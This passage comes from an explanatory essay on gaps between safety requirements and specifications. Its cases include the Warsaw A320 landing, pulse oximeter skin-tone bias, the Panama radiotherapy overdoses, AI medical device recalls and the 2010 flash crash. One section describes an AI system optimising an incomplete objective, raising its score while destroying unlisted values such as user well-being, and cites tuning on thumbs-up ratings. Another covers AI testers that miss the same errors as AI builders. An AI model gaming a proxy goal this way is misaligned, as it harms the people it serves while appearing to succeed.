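| Runway available, by Leyman's figure | 2,830 m |

Either change would have been just enough, and Leyman saw little point in looking for a single cause. An investigator can therefore find a gap in the specification even when the pilot made a mistake, without excusing the pilot.

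A second, less obvious problem was that the manuals allowed approach speeds close to the highest at which the logic worked. By Leyman's estimate, that was 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in wind shear, which left a margin of eight. Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left three, so even a crew that followed it would have had little room for a gust. This crew exceeded both limits and crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots too fast.

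The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would help with the first half of R but weaken the second, because a pilot could use it in the air by mistake. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus instead chose new logic that partly reduces lift as soon as the aircraft touches down.

### Seven kinds of gap

The three possible faults are too broad to use as a checklist, so the table below divides them into seven kinds of gap, each with a question to ask and an example from the invented monitor. One accident can involve several of these gaps.

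| Gap | Usual fault | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | R incomplete | What could injure someone even if every part works? | False alarms are so frequent that nurses mute the monitor |
| False assumption about the environment | W false | What must be true nearby for the sensor reading to mean what the designers think it means? | A fan moves the blanket, and the radar counts this as breathing |
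| False assumption about people | W false | What must users and bystanders do, and do they really do it? | At night, the only nurse is too far away to hear |
| Omitted group | W false or R incomplete | Who will use the product or be affected by it, but was missing from the test? | Patients with curved spines |
| Conflict between two rules | R impossible to meet | Can one situation trigger two rules that the system cannot both obey? | Alarms must be loud, and the ward must be quiet at night |
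| Interaction between systems | W false | What happens if another system nearby does its own job correctly? | The radar above the next bed disturbs the signal |
| Change after approval | W no longer true | What is different now from the day of approval? | The hospital buys air mattresses whose pumps rock the patient |

False assumptions about the environment often involve a sensor that measures a substitute for what people care about. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes an alarm meant to warn that water for firefighting had become unavailable. The alarm detected low pressure, so when someone shut off the supply by mistake, pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives a similar example of an infrared camera that detects workers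 by their body heat. The camera works only if their clothes let enough heat through, so the maker may have to restrict what workers can wear.

Assumptions about people are harder to check because people react to the machine and to each other. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) points out that an engineer cannot turn this rule into a specification without making assumptions about what the other driver might do. If a real driver does something else, the safety argument no longer holds.

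Two instructions in the Highway Code can also conflict. After overtaking, drivers should return to the left promptly, but without cutting in on the vehicle they have just passed. An instructor can teach a human learner how to balance the two, but an automated car needs a set distance or time. The conflict may be sharper beside a stopped school bus, if waiting for children means blocking other traffic.

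An investigator can look for omitted groups by comparing the people tested with the people the instructions cover. The same comparison matters for pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through skin. Changes after approval are easy to miss because the original safety argument may have been sound. An investigator has to check whether each assumption was still true on the day of the harm.

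### Why learning systems widen the semantic gap

Burton and colleagues trace the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend and what they specify, to three causes. The environment may be too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself may be hard to predict, and designers increasingly hand over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. The specification for an ordinary car's brakes can leave out what a ball rolling into the street might mean, because the driver will think of the child running after it. When software replaces the driver, someone has to make sure the system allows for that child.

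Instead of writing a definition of a pedestrian, developers can train a machine learning model on many pictures of pedestrians. But they then have to show that the model's learned behaviour matches what they intended, which may be just as hard. The model gives probabilities, and these can change abruptly. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a model gives an 83 per cent probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the probability falls to 26 per cent, and the model gives 67 per cent to a road sign.

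Training examples are also a kind of unwritten specification. Nobody reviews them one by one, and a system can learn the wrong thing from them. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that achieved high accuracy by relying on irrelevant features of the images. Such a system could meet a written accuracy requirement and then fail at a hospital whose images lack those features.

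The most dependable way to narrow the gap is to limit what the system does. Burton and colleagues describe cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, and others that stay within carefully mapped parts of a city. Developers can also use several kinds of sensor and check them against each other. These measures cost money or make the product less useful, so a maker may be tempted to relax them later.

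### Objectives that leave something out

An incomplete R is more dangerous when a system keeps adjusting its behaviour to score higher on a numerical goal, because it may sacrifice whatever the goal omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this makes people worse off than if they had never switched the system on.

In their mathematical model, people value L features of the world, but the system's goal includes only J of them (J < L). Because resources are limited, the features cannot all rise together. One of their examples, a service that recommends content, has four features, but two are enough to show the effect. Let A be advertising revenue and B the well-being of the community. People value the sum A + B, neither can fall below zero, and limited attention means that A² + B² cannot exceed 100. The system's goal is to raise A.

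| Stage | A | B | Value to people (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Best point | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Later | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The system helps a little at first, then does harm, while its score improves throughout. Someone who checked only early results would conclude that it worked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two theorems about this pattern, assuming that people always prefer more of each feature, that more of any feature uses more resources, and that the system's score rises with every feature it includes. The first theorem states that if the process settles at a final point, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature included in the score, so the process would not have settled.

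The second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For any level of value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. An omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough, and the system must keep pushing its score towards the maximum. Under these conditions, this happens whichever features the designer included, as long as at least one is missing. Without compactness, some incomplete goals can escape the guarantee.

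The conditions matter in practice. In the example, B cannot fall below zero, so people lose four points at most. If the service had started with A at 3 and B at 4, the same process would have raised the total from 7 to 10. The theorems also describe only where the process ends, not how long it takes. They apply poorly to a monitor whose software stays fixed after release, but better to a product that its developer keeps tuning towards a score, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

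One remedy in the model is to stop the system from changing anything its goal omits. If A starts at 3 and B at 4, the system could hold B at 4 and raise A to about 9.2, for a total of 13.2. But this requires protecting features that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider difficult.

People face the same difficulty when they write contracts, since no contract covers every event. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that wrongly specified goals are a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering. People fill many of the gaps in their contracts with their sense of what their community considers wrong. A builder whose contract does not mention the neighbour's fence will usually avoid knocking it down. The paper concludes that AI systems will need some technical equivalent of this restraint.

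### Looking for hazards when nothing breaks

Traditional safety analysis works out what would happen if a part broke. That would not have helped at Warsaw, where no part of the braking logic had broken. The international standard ISO 21448 deals with such cases for road vehicles. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains that the standard covers hazards from weaknesses in the intended function or its implementation. These include the limits of sensors and machine learning, and misuse that the maker could have foreseen.

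The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for a situation that exposes such a weakness. Low sun that blinds a camera is one example. The maker searches for triggering conditions, then changes the design or restricts where the vehicle can operate, and repeats the process. The maker must also argue that the conditions it has not found are unlikely enough to accept.

This last argument is the weakest part. According to Burton and McDermid, the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the remaining risk, and in complex systems some unknown triggering conditions will always remain. A blinding sun is an easy triggering condition to think of, but few people would list a fast landing on one leg on a flooded runway. Burton and McDermid therefore want systems that can also withstand events nobody foresaw.

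Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, helps with combinations of this kind. It treats an accident as a failure to control a process, even if every component works. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the steps, which would run as follows for the A320's spoilers:

1. Identify the accidents and hazards. The aircraft could fail to stop on the runway, or lose lift in the air.
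2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The pilots command the spoilers, the computer allows or blocks the command, and sensors on the landing gear report to the computer.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe if it is missing, if it comes in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time. Allowing the spoilers in flight is unsafe, and so is allowing them nine seconds after touchdown.
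4. Look for causes. Why might the sensors indicate that the aircraft is flying when it is on the runway? Lift could keep weight off the legs, or water could stop the wheels from turning.

The third step makes STPA useful for finding gaps because it requires the analyst to consider both halves of R. Otherwise, designers who worry about spoilers opening in flight may give too little thought to spoilers that stay shut on the ground. The fourth step still depends on the analyst's knowledge and imagination, and it is much easier to complete for Warsaw after the accident than it would have been before.

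### How often the specification is at fault

The best-known figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which studied 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
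| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The specification was therefore the main problem in about 15 of the 34 incidents. About seven more involved later changes, some of which may have made a sound specification outdated.

These figures suggest that specification faults are common enough for an investigator to look for them early, but they do not show that 44 per cent of all control failures begin with the specification. The sample is small, and HSE used the cases to teach readers about preventable faults, so it may not have chosen typical ones. The incidents are also old. *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis from the 1995 edition, although HSE maintains that the lessons still apply.

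Formally verified software offers a cleaner test, because a computer has checked a proof that the code meets its specification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The systems keep copies of data consistent across several computers. In more than eight months of searching, the team found 16 errors. Two were in the specifications or their tests, three in the verification tools, and 11 in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

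Researchers found no protocol errors in the verified systems, although mature unverified systems have many. But the proofs did not cover everything that could go wrong. In one system, the proved code relied on a network that never lost or repeated a message, and the actual network could do both. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, so that a user saw the reply to a request but not the request itself. In another system, the specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. If the request had been a payment, a customer could have paid twice without the server violating the specification.

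The three systems were research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on certain parts of them, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. A more recent post, Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, argues that formal specifications are rarely complete and that working code is only as sound as its writers' assumptions. The post discusses software based on Raft, a protocol that one of the three systems also used. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the earlier study reached a similar one.

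### Whether more programmers or more AI models would help

Giving the same specification to several independent teams and comparing their programs may not reveal its gaps, because the teams can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 people worked separately to write a missile-defence program from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

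In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models, each in three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests. They then ran each program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Changing the model or the language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

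The main shared error was in geometry. The specification clearly required programs to check whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size, but the task was easy to get wrong. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5.

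Real ambiguity explained a smaller share of the errors. Two clauses left it unclear which of two methods the programmer should use to measure an angle. The methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic but can differ once the computer rounds. Ron and colleagues write that most errors go back to weaknesses in the specification, which seems too strong given their own finding about the circles.

Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, but the vote failed when at least two of the three shared an error. Disagreement between programs can also be an easy way to find ambiguous clauses, since it shows where readers have understood the text differently. It cannot reveal a hazard that the specification never mentions, because all the programs may agree and still be unsafe. Ron and colleagues judged each program against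 a reference program based on the same specification, so their experiment could not have detected such an omission either.

The problem extends to AI models that check other models' work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses it as a formula. Let *b* be the chance that the builder makes an error on a given task, and *t* the chance that the tester misses it. The average chance that an error gets through is

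E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E means the average over all tasks and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 are hard, and that both the builder and the tester always fail on those and never on the rest. Each has a failure rate of 10 per cent. If their failures were independent, 1 per cent of tasks would end with an undetected error. The real figure is 10 per cent.

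Ghanem suggests that different models, conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can restore some independence for the errors they cover. But an error in the specification can pass every check that compares the code with the specification, so Ghanem leaves people with authority over what the specification should require. Ghanem acknowledges that the wider claim, that AI builders, defenders and testers with shared origins all fail together, is still a hypothesis.

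### Why no list of hazards is provably complete

To prove that a list of hazards is complete, an engineer would need a full description of everything that could happen around the system, but writing that description raises the same problem of completeness. A computer can sometimes check every possible case within a mathematical model, but no calculation within the model can show that it includes everything that matters. Burton and McDermid use the term "ontological uncertainty" for complete ignorance of something relevant, and note that resolving it takes measures from outside the system.

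Testing can only limit the risk. A fleet of test cars that encounters no new triggering conditions may still have missed rare ones, and the result means little for customers who will drive on roads unlike the test roads.

Adler and Klaes recommend that makers write down how they derived their assumptions and why they believe the list is complete, so that an auditor can challenge the reasoning. But the auditor may miss the same hazard the engineers missed, especially if they have similar training. A hazard missing from the list is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the maker was careless. Records of what the maker searched for, whom it consulted and which conditions it dismissed are usually better evidence.

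## Medical devices that passed their tests and still harmed patients

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Doctors use its readings to decide who needs extra oxygen and how urgently a patient needs care. Oximeters tend to read too high on people with dark skin. The FDA asked makers to include a few such people in their accuracy tests, but a device could pass while misreading all of them.

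### How an oximeter turns light into a number

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs red and infrared light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Lee, Quinn and Patel, in *Pulse Oximeters*, an FDA presentation, describe how the device uses this difference:

1. The clip shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) into the finger, and a detector measures how much of each comes through.
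2. Each heartbeat pushes more arterial blood into the finger, so part of the signal rises and falls with the pulse. Skin, bone and veins absorb a steady amount.
3. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one: R = (AC_red / DC_red) ÷ (AC_infrared / DC_infrared).
4. The device looks up R in a table that the maker built from earlier measurements, and displays the matching oxygen saturation, which is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

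In theory, skin pigment cancels out in step 3 because it dims the pulsing and steady parts equally. But the light source emits a band of wavelengths, and pigment absorbs some of them more than others. The light that reaches the blood may therefore differ from the light the table assumes. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a supporting simulation in which the width of the band affected the size of the error.

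The only way to check a reading is to take blood from an artery and measure its oxygen directly. This is painful and slow, so doctors usually rely on the clip.

### What the accuracy test averages away

In guidance published in 2013, the FDA recommended that oximeter makers test their devices on at least ten healthy adults and collect at least 200 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood measurement. At least two volunteers, or 15 per cent of the group if that was more, should have dark skin. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls to about 70 per cent. Staff may warm the skin to improve circulation and cover the clip to keep out stray light, which makes accurate readings easier to get than on a hospital ward.

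The maker then combines all the readings into one figure, the root mean square error:

A_rms = √( Σ(oximeter reading − blood measurement)² / n )

where n is the number of pairs. Suppose that ten volunteers give 20 pairs each and the limit is three percentage points. The device is wrong by 1.5 points on every reading from eight light-skinned volunteers, and reads five points too high every time on two dark-skinned ones. The result is √((160 × 1.5² + 40 × 5²) / 200), or about 2.6, so the device passes. A patient who resembled the last two volunteers and had a true saturation of 87 per cent would see 92 on the screen.

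Squaring the errors also hides whether a reading was too high or too low, although readings that are too high are usually more dangerous. Lee and colleagues also criticise the test for pooling results across the whole range from 70 to 100 per cent, not checking accuracy at the levels where doctors make decisions, and including too few people to detect a difference between groups.

The problem was already known in 2013. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high on healthy volunteers with dark skin, and later found that the error was largest at saturations below 80 per cent. The guidance included people with dark skin in the test but set no separate pass mark for them.

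### What the error meant in hospitals

In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood measurements taken within ten minutes. They used records from patients receiving oxygen at Michigan's hospital in 2020 and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88 per cent when the oximeter showed 92 to 96 per cent, a range that would reassure many doctors.

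| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and heart function hardly changed them. But the study has limits. Race is a rough substitute for skin colour, and a patient's oxygen can change in ten minutes. Doctors also tend to take arterial blood from patients they are worried about, so the rates may be lower among patients in general. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that most such studies combine oximeters from different manufacturers, which may hide good models among bad ones.

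Later work supports the main finding. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same difference on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. Lee and colleagues' presentation includes an FDA review of 22 studies of past patient records. Nineteen of those studies found a significant link between race and either average error or low oxygen levels that the device missed.

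The average error of a pulse oximeter is often small. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of about 151,000 paired readings in which oximeters read 0.6 points too high on average in Black patients and 0.2 points too low in white patients. But the readings were more scattered in Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points against 6.3. With a wider spread, more patients get readings far from their true value, even if the average error looks acceptable.

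The evidence that these errors harmed patients is weaker than the evidence that they occurred. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* cites research linking them to delayed COVID-19 treatment and delayed oxygen, and MDedge's *Pulse oximeters lead to less oxygen supplementation for people of color* describes a study linking them to patients receiving less oxygen. *Disparities in hypoxemia detection by pulse oximetry across self-identified racial groups*, which covered three US medical centres, found higher mortality among patients whose low oxygen the device had missed, though those patients may have been sicker to begin with. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, called the evidence on treatment suggestive and found too few comparable studies for a firm conclusion. Still, doctors probably treat low oxygen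 less well when their main instrument misses it.

The usual system for reporting problems produced little evidence of the error, because a nurse who sees 94 per cent on the screen has no reason to file a report. The FDA received 12,248 reports about oximeters between 2000 and October 2023. According to Lee and colleagues, FDA staff read the 681 that mentioned skin or a death, and found 101 that might have involved a wrong reading. Only three of these mentioned African American race, and three mentioned skin pigmentation.

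An oximeter that passed the recommended test met the FDA's 2013 guidance, which was not legally binding. Some of the devices in Sjoding's older data probably reached the market under earlier guidance from 1992, and makers can sell oximeters for sport or general wellness without meeting either. For a device that followed the 2013 guidance, the gap came from omitting a group and falsely assuming that one table relating light to oxygen works well enough for every skin colour.

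### The Panama radiotherapy overdoses

The test handled skin colour badly, even though it was a known problem. In Panama, patients received too much radiation because hospital staff used software in a way nobody had tested.

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated cancer with a beam of radiation from a cobalt source. Staff placed metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue, and planning software calculated how long each treatment should last. Multidata, a company in St. Louis, made the software, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001).

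After patients began to die, Panama asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to investigate. IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes how the overdoses began. The software accepted no more than four blocks for each beam when it mapped the dose, but one doctor wanted five. At first, staff left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000, they found that they could trace several blocks as if they were one, by following all the inner edges in one loop and all the outer edges in another. The result depended on the direction of the loops:

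| How staff entered the blocks | Treatment time the software calculated |
|---|---|
| Each block separately | Correct |
| All blocks as one, both loops in the same direction | About twice the correct time |
| All blocks as one, loops in opposite directions | Essentially correct |

The screen showed the same diagram of the blocks whether the calculation was right or wrong, and the software gave no warning. Consultants from the MD Anderson hospital in the United States reproduced the error but could not fully explain it. They suspected the software was not counting scattered radiation.

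The error affected 28 patients with pelvic cancers, most of whom received about double the prescribed dose. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* reports that 478 patients were treated for pelvic cancers in the same period. In November 2000, doctors noticed unusually long-lasting diarrhoea and asked the hospital's physicists to check the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because they checked only whether staff had copied the computer's figures correctly, not whether the figures were right. The physicists discovered the problem in March 2001. By the time the IAEA team visited that May, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. The team expected serious complications in about three-quarters of the survivors.

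Outside auditors had tested the software in February 1999 and again in February 2001, while the overdoses were continuing. They entered simple cases, such as a beam with one or two blocks, and measured the dose in a tank of water. The measured doses were within about 2 per cent of the intended dose. Nobody told the second group of auditors about the new way of entering blocks, and the hospital had no written procedure that could have alerted them. The IAEA later confirmed that the radiation machine was also working properly.

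### Whether Panama was a user error, a software fault or a gap

The staff were arguably at fault. The manual implied that they should enter each block separately, and told users to check results by independent means. The staff adopted a new method without testing it, though a hand calculation of one treatment time would have shown that it was twice as long as it should have been. The radiotherapy department had also been waiting since 1997 for official authorisation, partly because it had not given the regulator its quality assurance procedures.

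But the manual never explained how to trace a block. The clearest hint, that the software treated each block as a separate outline, appeared in a chapter on calculation methods, not in the data-entry instructions. A busy physicist could easily have missed it. The software accepted an outline it could not handle and produced a believable answer, when it could have rejected the outline or displayed a warning.

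Whether this counts as a software fault depends on the maker's design documents. The program broke its specification if those documents required it to reject invalid outlines. But they may have covered only blocks entered one at a time, on the assumption that users would always enter data that way, in which case the program met its specification. The second case seems more likely, because the calculation worked in tests for the inputs that the manual seems to have intended. The IAEA did not assign legal responsibility, but it recommended that hospitals check treatment times by hand, and that manufacturers make software as foolproof as possible and warn users who depart from the instructions.

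### What 510(k) clearance tests

Oximeters reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, as do nearly all AI medical devices. The maker names a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective. The evidence may include laboratory measurements, software tests and, for some devices such as oximeters, tests on people.

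As with the bedside monitor, a new oximeter can inherit its predicate's errors. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) points out that a device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it. The lighter review can also matter in court, because the US Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) protects makers from many injury claims only if their devices went through full approval.

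Clearance also does not require proof that patients do better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices. Most measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar, and only three used an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life as their main measure. Nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup of patients, and three for race or ethnicity.

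These counts may be too low, because the researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages. A device can also be useful without a trial of its effect on survival, particularly if it only sharpens an image.

### How often makers recall AI devices

Four studies have examined recalls of AI devices in the United States, using overlapping lists. Their counts differ partly because one device can have several recalls.

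*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Of these events, 43.4 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The higher odds for publicly traded companies could be partly because larger companies may sell more units and so hear about more problems. The study left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls.

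Windecker and colleagues compiled the list of 903 devices that Ren and colleagues later used. They counted recalled devices instead of recall events, and found that makers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8 per cent), after a median of 1.2 years. Among the devices with a clinical study, fewer than a third had results reported by sex and fewer than a quarter by age.

Ren and colleagues added problem reports from the FDA and from regulators in 18 European countries. Products that combined software with hardware were recalled at about 4.5 times the rate of software alone, which suggests that some recalls had little to do with AI. The records of 12 of the 43 recalled devices included usage problems, meaning that somebody did not use the device as the maker expected. The records list problems that a device had at some point, which may not have led to its recall.

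In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) collected 162 recalls of AI devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) between 1997 and March 2024, and sorted them by the root cause listed in the agency's database. The maker normally supplies this cause, and the FDA checks whether it makes sense.

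### How many recalls come from specification gaps

The FDA's database has no category for specification gaps, so the last column of the table below gives a rough judgement of where they could be hidden. The counts are from Chen and colleagues.

| Recorded root cause | Recalls | Could it include specification gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | Yes, mixed with ordinary bugs |
| Still under investigation by the maker | 37 | Unknown |
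| Process design or process control | 22 | Rarely, since these mostly concern production |
| Device design | 13 | Yes |
| Software changes | 7 | Sometimes |
| Use error | 2 | Yes, if the maker should have foreseen the error |
| Other causes | 13 | Occasionally |

The two main design categories contain 81 recalls, or half the total. Adding the unfinished investigations brings the figure to 118, or 73 per cent. Specification gaps could have caused anywhere from a few per cent to well over half of the recalls, and a narrower estimate isn't possible from the published data. If the maker of the invented bedside monitor recalled it, "software design" would be a natural label for the cause whether a programmer had mistyped a formula or the company had forgotten about patients with curved spines.

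The other studies' categories have the same weakness. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* attributes 109 of its 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors, but doesn't explain why those errors occurred. "Usage" is also ambiguous, because a clinician may have been careless or the maker may have misunderstood how clinicians work. To separate gaps from bugs, a researcher would have to compare each recall notice with the device's specification, which makers rarely publish.

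### Reported injuries in AI-assisted sinus surgery

It is hard to tell a specification gap from other causes of harm while the facts are in dispute, as recent reports about a surgical device show. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the report to 9 February 2026.

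Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. In the about three years that the system had been on the market before then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments.

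The increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that AI caused the injuries. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and more reports could mean surgeons were using the system more often. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury.

Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations have sued in Texas. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the product. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims. If the 80 per cent target existed and the system met it, the target could be the defect. An investigator would need to know what the figure measured, because mislabelling a planning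 image is much less dangerous than showing an instrument in the wrong position next to an artery.

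## Trading systems that followed their instructions

Trading programs are harder to judge than medical devices, which investigators can usually examine in isolation. The programs respond to each other's orders, so one can do exactly what its owner asked and still help to cause a crash. This happened in US markets during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon, the mutual fund manager Waddell & Reed decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its investments against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The firm used a program that sold contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

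No regulator had certified this program. The specification it met was its owner's instruction. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report on the crash that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2014), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account at length, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, reconstruct the same minutes from exchange records. Together they give this timeline:

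| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling in a market that is already falling |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins its steepest fall |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini is 5.1 per cent below its 2:32 price, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
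| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

Buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day, when an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. Buyers entered new orders during the pause.

### How resale increased the selling

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold many contracts for long. When they tried to sell what they had bought, they found few other buyers and traded mostly with each other. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

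All this resale counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. Suppose, as a simplification, that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, it will sell 0.09 × (10,000 + *kS*) in the next.

| Minute | Program's sales if *k* = 5 | Program's sales if *k* = 12 |
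|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 4,055 |

When *k* is 5, sales level off at about 1,640 contracts a minute. When *k* is above roughly 11, sales grow without limit, even though no new investors are buying. The real market was more complicated because many other people were selling too. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute.

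Waddell & Reed had made a similar sale within the previous year. According to the joint report, the first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, because the firm combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. On 6 May, the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement was to sell the contracts without driving the price down too far, and the specification was the 9 per cent rule. Following the rule would meet the requirement only if high volume meant that many investors wanted to buy. That assumption about the environment is usually reasonable, but it failed once the volume came from other programs reselling the same contracts.

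### The cancelled trades

The fall spread from futures to individual shares, where some firms had to quote prices continuously. These firms also followed their rules, which allowed them to post a placeholder bid of one cent that they never expected anyone to accept. When the higher bids disappeared, sell orders with no price limit were filled at the placeholder price.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Many of the trades came from small investors' orders. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

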